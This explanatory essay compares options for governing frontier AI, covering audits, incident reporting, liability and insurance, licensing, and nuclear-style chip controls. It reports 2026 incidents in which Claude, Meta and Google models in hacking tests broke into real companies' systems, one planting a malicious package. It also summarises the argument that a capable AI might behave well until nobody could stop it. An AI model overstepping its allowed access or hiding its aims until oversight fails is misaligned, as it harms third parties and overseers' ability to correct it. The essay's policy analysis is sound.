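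The company under audit usually pays the auditor. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI company. Still, it is good evidence that an auditor's independence affects what the auditor reports. Brundage and colleagues want urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the client, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" like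 the one Congress created after the Enron scandal.

It isn't obvious that private firms should do the audits. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as OpenAI's plan, points out that hardly any firms are qualified to audit frontier AI. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. She suggests that a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. She also notes that the audits OpenAI wants would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

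Voluntary audits also need a source of demand. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and decide how far insurers must cover AI risks. A developer that refused an audit might then lose contracts or insurance, but it could still release its model.

### Reporting and investigating accidents

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

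The FAA responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. Someone who files within ten days can also escape an FAA fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people with a recent violation. The system has received more than two million reports.

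The United States separates accident investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1974, partly because it sometimes has to criticise the FAA. Its findings on the cause of a crash are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to withhold information.

Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, wants AI accidents investigated the way air crashes are ("tin kickers" are the people who pick through wreckage). He says crash investigators ask why an action made sense to the people involved, rather than looking for a culprit and a broken rule. They examine the whole system, including the regulator, and involve everyone concerned while keeping control of the conclusions. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona.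 Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a video. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board also found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and they criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight.

Macrae admits that the weak point is the National Transportation Safety Board's lack of power to enforce its recommendations. After the board investigated a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, Tesla did not even acknowledge its recommendations. Uber promised a safety management system but gave itself up to five years to build one. In aviation, the FAA can turn the board's recommendations into orders that every airline must obey.

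AI companies had a chance to test their own incident reporting in the summer of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly left connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, carrying on despite signs that the targets were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and *The Indian Express*'s *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar events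 at Meta and Google.

Anthropic's report contains detail that other developers can learn from, including conclusions that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic was investigating itself, and no American agency has the safety board's power to demand the test records from all three companies, compare the failures and tell every developer what to fix.

California's reporting law probably did not require these disclosures. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would create a national reporting system without the condition about death or injury. Whether Anthropic's incidents qualified would then depend on the meaning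 of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Khan expects trouble with such terms. Congress ordered the reporting of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which attacks count. She adds that developers cannot see what happens to an open-weight model after others download it, so incident reporting would largely miss those models.

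Reporting also depends on employees feeling safe to speak up. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although doing so was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing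 openly. Korbak and Balesni had earlier co-written one of the AI safety case papers that the York engineers criticise.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Companies do need to protect secrets, some of which could help an attacker, and even aviation's reporting scheme does not excuse deliberate violations. But a pilot knows in advance where to send a report and what protection it brings. California's law protects safety staff who take certain serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, even though supporters of audits expect evaluators to learn much of what they need from employees.

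### An industry that inspects itself

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at a plant every couple of years, watching people work, and then grade the plant from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but the institute's president reveals them once a year at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance premium.

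The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes why the institute worked. After Three Mile Island, regulators ordered expensive changes at every American reactor, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Another accident might have ended the industry, so each company had good reason to care how the others ran their plants. The companies could also be open with one another, because most sold electricity in their own territories and didn't compete for customers. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s, although the regulator's new rules also contributed.

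Even so, the institute sometimes needed the regulator. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a harsh letter, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

The nearest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers set up in 2023. Its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses, but it does not send inspectors to grade them. The companies also compete hard, so one could gain customers from another's accident. But they share some of the political risk. After the break-ins of 2026, senators called for testing that would cover every leading developer. If AI companies expected one firm's accident to bring strict rules or higher premiums for all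 of them, they would have more reason to inspect each other. That expectation is now much weaker than it was among nuclear operators after 1979.

### Laws that require explanations

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Only California's law is in force so far. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York's will give them 72 hours. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says that California established the disclosures, New York adopted much the same approach, and Illinois added a requirement for independent verification. Lehane is head of global affairs at OpenAI, which wants states to copy these laws closely until Congress replaces them with a single national law.

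OpenAI's plan for that national law goes further than any state's law. Once it had the staff and equipment, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would examine each model, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommend changes. The developer would then decide what to do, publish the findings and explain its response. If the center missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

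Khan thinks this makes the evaluation closer to advice than to a requirement. She argues that publicity and the prospect of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe the evaluators predicted. The deadline makes this worse, because the centre will be most likely to miss it when it has the most models to examine. An earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, and the centre would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. She suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. But she also sees value in not letting one government office decide what a company may publish.

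The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) puts more pressure on developers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the duties in the July version grow with a company's size:

| Developer of a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Also publish and obey a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
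| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Also retain a licensed verifier with continuous access |

The verifier would address Khan's complaint about companies that set themselves easy rules by judging whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' text would require the government to revoke the verifier's licence if officials found that a model it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The developer would still pay for its yearly audit, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol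 Releases, but asked for further improvements.

The bill gives the government a limited power to intervene in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Nobody would need permission to release a model, so the power falls far short of the approval system for medicines. But its inclusion suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think explanations and audits would be enough in an emergency.

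The sharpest disagreement has been over state laws. An earlier draft would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version was narrower, but it would still have barred states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Large developers would have had at least a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. If the bar took effect immediately, California's existing rules could have lapsed before the federal ones replaced them. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's plan. December's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House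 referred the original bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and Congress has not passed either version.

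## The case for liability and existing law over new safety regulators

Sceptics of new safety agencies think the comparison with medicines and aircraft fails because approval and audits would both require someone to judge an AI model in general, before anyone knows much about how people will use it. A medicine treats particular illnesses and an airliner carries passengers, so their regulators know what to test. One customer might use an AI model to check a tax return, while another uses the same model to write phishing emails. Because the harm depends on the use, the sceptics want the agencies that already oversee hospitals, banks and transport to govern AI in those sectors, and the courts to make people pay for the damage they cause.

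Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a key debate in AI policy. They propose regulating large developers as companies instead.

### Regulating AI where people use it

Existing law already covers a good deal of AI. The FDA reviews software that reads medical scans. American lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, even when a model made the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal relied on existing law and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that attorneys general in states including New Jersey and California think their laws on fraud, discrimination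 and consumer protection already apply to AI.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* builds a general theory on cases like these. The rules on injury, contract and fraud are old and abstract, and they have worked for one invention after another. A legislature that writes special rules for a new technology has to guess how it will develop from information scattered among thousands of firms and users. Wrong guesses tend to last, because changing a rule is so slow and legally risky for American agencies that they often don't try.

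Licensing AI would require a lot of guesses. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined what a licensing authority would have to do. Car crash tests imitate common collisions, so their results help predict how safe a car will be on the road. But the makers of a general-purpose model don't know most of its uses when they finish it, so the regulator would have no typical uses on which to base its tests. The authority would also have to decide which of a developer's frequent updates changed a model enough to need a new licence.

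Guha and colleagues also questioned whether the model was the right thing to regulate. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that, in an hour, chatbots had suggested four possible pandemic germs to students without scientific training and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. Their comparison concerned the chatbots of 2023, so it is no guide to today's. They also did not argue for relying on liability, since they found similar faults in disclosure, registration and auditing.

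Existing law is less reassuring when companies dispute that it applies to AI. The online journal Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislators that general laws make AI laws unnecessary, then telling judges that those laws were not written for AI. It cites lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, including one that a Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her teenage son's death. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, but the parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on that argument.

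Many sceptics of new safety regulators also want Congress to override state AI laws. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing. But most American liability law is state law, so if Congress overrides too much of it, victims could lose the right to bring the lawsuits that are supposed to replace a regulator.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

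In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known account of why AI doesn't need the kind of exceptions made for nuclear power. They expect AI to spread as electricity did, slowed by the need to reorganise work around it. They argue that businesses will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at smaller ones. They call a catastrophe caused by an AI acting against its operators' intentions "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

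They think rules that apply before release suit AI badly, because many of its risks are hard to find without using it. They think liability "fares better", but it can be hard to prove what caused an injury, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. They put most weight on resilience, a society's ability to deal with harm when it occurs. For biological attacks, that means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, measures that apply whether or not the attacker used AI. For hacking, it means paying people to report flaws and helping hospitals and schools fix them. They also support incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, so they agree with supporters of audits on a good deal.

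Kapoor and Narayanan think licences would be easy to evade and risky. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, criminals can ignore a licence, and enforcement would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. If licensing left only a few developers, thousands of products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, puts the gap between the best closed models and freely available ones at a few months at most. They accept that testing before release could give defenders those months to prepare.

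Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unexpected inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anybody could download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet favoured attackers, with teenagers bringing down major websites, and that AI might do the same for a while. They also admit that the US government has done little about resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is a serious weakness because they offer resilience as the practical alternative to licensing.

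The break-ins of summer 2026 also count against their assumption that businesses will trust AI models only after careful trials. Those models got access to other companies' systems because somebody had set up a test wrongly.

### Political favour and free speech

Sceptics worry as much about the officials who could block a model as about the delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Neil Chilson's newsletter, opens with deaths it attributes to slow drug approval. Officials get the blame when a drug hurts people, but seldom when a good drug arrives late, so they are too cautious. The essay predicts that delaying an AI model would do even more harm, because it would hold up work across the whole economy. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to reach the market with the 10 to 15 months a model often stays current. The comparison overstates the delay from licensing,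 since most of a drug's development time goes on discovery and trials, but even a review of a few months would take up much of a model's useful life.

Castro (2026) argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that an AI model is more like a publication than a drug. Americans can sue over a fraudulent or defamatory book, but courts rarely allow prior restraint, in which officials must approve a book before it is published. Castro also thinks that giving the government a veto over new models would turn technical decisions into political ones. He suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War in early 2026 would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all the company's new models. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, imagines officials asking a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal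 policy".

China's approval process, whose list of risks begins with political content, shows that the fear of safety rules restricting speech is reasonable. It applies less to testing whether a model can hack into a power station's computers, because hacking is not expressing an opinion. But a law limited to such tests might not entirely remove the pressure to restrict speech. The Cato Institute warns that even voluntary standards and audits can lead developers to block lawful speech as a precaution, and recommends requiring standards to be neutral about content.

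Officials can also pressure companies without a licensing law. After the government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. He dislikes FDA-style approval but grants that it would at least provide technical reasons, a chance to appeal and oversight by Congress. He asks Congress for a law limited to significant risks. On the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar complaint about the government's voluntary testing framework. Both criticisms concern arbitrary power, which a licensing law with clear limits might restrain better than no law at all.

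Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the campaign group Encode, raises a different objection. She thinks many of the worst risks come from how developers use models inside their own companies. A barrier to release would do nothing about those risks, and outside experts would have to wait longer to examine the models.

### How liability makes a firm careful

Under the law of negligence, a firm pays for an injury only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the chance of the damage it would prevent multiplied by the size of that damage. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

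Strict liability would spare judges from deciding how many weeks of testing a new AI model needs, which few of them could do. The developer, which knows its model better than anyone, would weigh the cost of more testing against the damages it might owe. It would also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could prevent, which gives it a reason not to release a model whose dangers outweigh its benefits. The drawback is that careful firms would pay too, and some might abandon useful products.

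Either rule, like a fine, loses its force once the damage exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose that a strictly liable developer is choosing how much safety work to do on a model that might cause a $40 billion accident:

| Safety work | Cost of the work | Chance of an accident | Cost plus average damage | Cost plus average payment by a firm with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 2% | $800 million | $100 million |
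| Good | $40 million | 1% | $440 million | $90 million |
| Thorough | $200 million | 0.3% | $320 million | $215 million |

A developer that could pay for the whole accident would do the thorough work, which is also the best choice for society. A developer with $5 billion in assets would stop at "good", because going further would cost it another $160 million and reduce its average payments by only $35 million. It would need assets of about $23 billion before the thorough work saved it as much as it cost.

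Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer had to insure against the full $40 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the average damage, the premium would be $400 million after good safety work and $120 million after thorough work. The developer would save $280 million in premiums by spending $160 million. But the insurer has to know which developers have done the thorough work, so it must inspect them, much as a regulator would.

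*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, explains that insurers already ask companies seeking cover against hacking to fill in a long questionnaire about their defences, and charge them less if those defences are good. But Semafor reports that in the 2010s insurers lacked past data on hacking, priced the risk badly and lost heavily before they raised premiums and narrowed their cover.

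### The nuclear insurance system

In 1957 private insurers would cover an American nuclear plant for only $60 million, far too little for a serious accident. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act, which it has revised several times. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the system as of 2022; the amounts have risen since.

Each nuclear plant's owner bought $450 million of insurance against damage outside the site from a group of 22 insurers, for an average of about $1.3 million a year. If the damage from an accident at any plant exceeded that coverage, every operator in the country owed up to $131 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors, this second layer came to about $12.5 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% could add roughly $600 million. The industry's liability stopped there, and Congress would decide how to cover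 any remaining damage.

The insurance also covers accidents caused by a supplier, so victims do not have to work out whether the operator or a manufacturer was at fault. In a serious enough accident, they do not have to prove negligence either. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet reached the second layer of insurance.

The cap has the same effect as the $5 billion limit in the table. Operators do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents, so liability alone gives them too little reason to prevent one. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost its Japanese operator tens of billions of dollars in compensation, well above the American cap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licences and inspections have to make up for this weak incentive.

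In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to insure against them. The same year, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a small accident that could easily have become an uninsurable one. The damages would reflect the risk of the larger accident, so the developer would pay for that risk while it still had money.

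A shared pool would be harder to build for AI. If five frontier developers each owed $131 million, they would raise $655 million. To match the nuclear pool of 2022, each would have to owe about $2.5 billion. Large developers might be able to pay that, but the pool would still cover only part of a catastrophe. As with mutual inspection, competition between developers would also make them less willing to share what they knew.

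### What insurers will cover in 2026

Most insurance policies still do not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so companies and insurers are left to argue about claims afterwards. Three standard clauses for ordinary business policies now let insurers exclude injuries, damage or reputational harm arising from generative AI, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that more insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use them. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use or development of AI.

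Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. AIG told regulators in Illinois that it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to *The coverage gap*, an article in the AI Central newsletter. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard clauses, told Insurance Journal that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Others may charge extra for the risk instead. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government help to build a proper market.

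New companies are trying to fill the gap. Trout, who now works for one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Another start-up, Harbor, plans to monitor all of a client's AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is close to what an insurer should do under the theory. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, so it would need much richer partners to cover large losses.

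Developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. In October 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of cover for AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic used some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. EconoFact reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money in place of insurance. That would help to pay victims, but it would remove the outside inspection that an insurer provides.

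### Catastrophes, untraceable harm and the use of both systems

Before selling shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers were able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurers use past claims to set prices. AI lawsuits rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study cited by Insurance Journal, but they have mostly concerned copyright, patents, privacy, discrimination and misleading investors, so insurers can learn very little from them about the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) generally prefers existing laws to new ones, but he does not see how a market for such risks would work without better data.

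Lorica also asks how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company using it. Contracts can settle some of this between businesses. They wouldn't help a hospital whose attackers used three models, one of them downloaded years earlier and altered by strangers. The hospital could sue the attackers if it found them, but it might never learn which models they had used. Victims of an engineered virus would face the same problem. Liability works best for harms like the one in the Air Canada case, with a known victim, a known company and modest damages.

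The older industries use liability and licensing together. An American airline needs a certificate to fly and must also carry accident insurance or set aside enough money of its own. A company launching a rocket needs a licence from the FAA, which also sets how much insurance the company must buy. Drug companies face lawsuits even over approved medicines. In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the damages Diana Levine had won after losing an arm to an injected anti-nausea drug, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

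Combining safety regulation with liability can be expensive. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, blaming lawsuits, and resumed only after Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. A regulator's approval can also weaken liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks many injury claims under state law. If Congress required approval for AI models, it would have to decide whether people could still sue the developer of an approved one.

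## The case that only nuclear-style controls are strong enough

Rules for aircraft and medicines improved because people could learn from failures and try again, as Boeing and the FAA did after the 787's battery fires. Supporters of nuclear-style controls think this method would fail for the most capable future AI systems, because the first serious accident might leave nobody able to correct it.

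Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, gave the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can't be sure what aims an AI system has acquired in training. Overseers can switch off a misbehaving system while it is weaker than they are, but a much more capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it. Its results in earlier tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave after that point, and its developers would have to get everything right the first time.

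The case for nuclear-style controls depends largely on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. If they do, small failures should give some warning, as the break-ins of summer 2026 did. But that warning came from models that people could still switch off, and nobody has evidence from a model that can't be switched off.

On this argument, control also has to begin before a model is released. An unfinished airliner endangers hardly anyone outside the factory, but a developer might lose control of a model during training, before any regulator had considered its release. Plutonium is dangerous even in storage, so governments control the material itself as well as the products made from it. Anthropic wants AI rules modelled on aviation, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they may not be enough for long. He wrote in his June 2026 essay that the most powerful systems might come to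 look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and need more aggressive measures, though he didn't want governments to adopt those yet.

### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Reactor licensing guards against accidents, while nuclear safeguards are meant to detect a government secretly turning civilian material into bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, applies these safeguards in more than 180 countries.

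Safeguards work because the ingredients of a bomb are scarce. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. Raising the proportion takes a large plant, such as one with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. A country with neither material can't build a bomb, however good its physicists are.

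A government first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Each operator then keeps accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 200 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the staff measure everything and find 597 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors would want to know whether ordinary measurement error could explain the gap.

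Inspectors also check the operator's figures. They weigh containers picked at random, send samples to their own laboratories, and install cameras and seals that reveal tampering. Large plants need these precautions most. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

Checking a country's declared nuclear material cannot reveal a plant that nobody declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while they checked its declared material. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which governments report on more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of hidden work. Detecting a violation may still not be enough to stop it. In 1992 inspectors' samples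 indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused the further inspections they wanted, announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Counting chips

Several proposals for AI would have governments control advanced chips much as they control uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2024 report in which Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that chips give governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips.

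Governments would declare large data centres instead of reactors and enrichment plants. Such data centres are hard to hide. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, for three months if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts.

Officials would keep a register of chips in place of material accounting, and owners would report every sale, move or loss. Inspectors can count chips exactly, which they can't do with plutonium dissolved in acid. But the register would start with gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between ten thousand and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

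Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors would check that the log accounted for the recorded weights. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 5% of a data centre's chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time. The method requires chips whose records the owner can't falsify, and it doesn't cover chips that inspectors don't know exist.

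Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear arms control Hatz also reviews, thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have managed before if governments focus on hardware and prepare inspection methods early. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect than nuclear material, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them without repeating the training. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a limit on chips would have to tighten over time.

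### What researchers have learned from the nuclear case

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that used nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. She also followed up their references, and left out works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. She sorted the 43 that remained into four problem areas:

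- The early control of a powerful technology. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers can't put off safety work until the last moment and count on secrecy to give them time.
- Security and rivalry between states. A model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that investment in safety can actually raise the risk, by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
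- International institutions and agreements. Many authors consider an "IAEA for AI", but most of them stress how badly the agency's methods fit software.
- Safety regulation within a country. These authors, who draw on nuclear power stations more than weapons, are the most optimistic about adapting existing rules.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where nobody could copy the nuclear policy. Theories of deterrence help researchers describe competition over AI, including how it differs from the Cold War. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings, and the radical plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally ambitious plans for AI.

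This is a reasonable case for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for nuclear-style controls. Hatz selected works that drew lessons from the nuclear case, so she was unlikely to find many authors who thought it offered none. Diplomats once took a radical plan seriously, but that is no evidence that it would have worked.

Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software, that private companies dominate it, and that it has uses throughout the economy. Counting chips partly answers the first objection. Private ownership looks like a less serious obstacle, because nuclear safeguards already cover private companies through the governments that license them. The breadth of AI's uses is a harder problem. Inspectors can measure the difference between weapons material and most reactor fuel, which is only 3% to 5% uranium-235. But the same chips can run a hospital's software and train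 a dangerous model. Alan Hickey, drawing on the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles, argues that engineers need to make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart. Until they do, inspectors would have to look closely at commercial work, and companies and governments would worry about spying.

### What it took to get a nuclear agreement

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. According to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz cites, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make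 American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, required much less. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other signatories agreed not to build any and to accept IAEA inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely before the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

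This history is discouraging for anyone who believes AI allows no second attempt. The treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and by then four more countries had the bomb. It also let the leading nuclear powers keep their arsenals, whereas an agreement to prevent dangerous AI would have to restrain the United States and China, the countries furthest ahead. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

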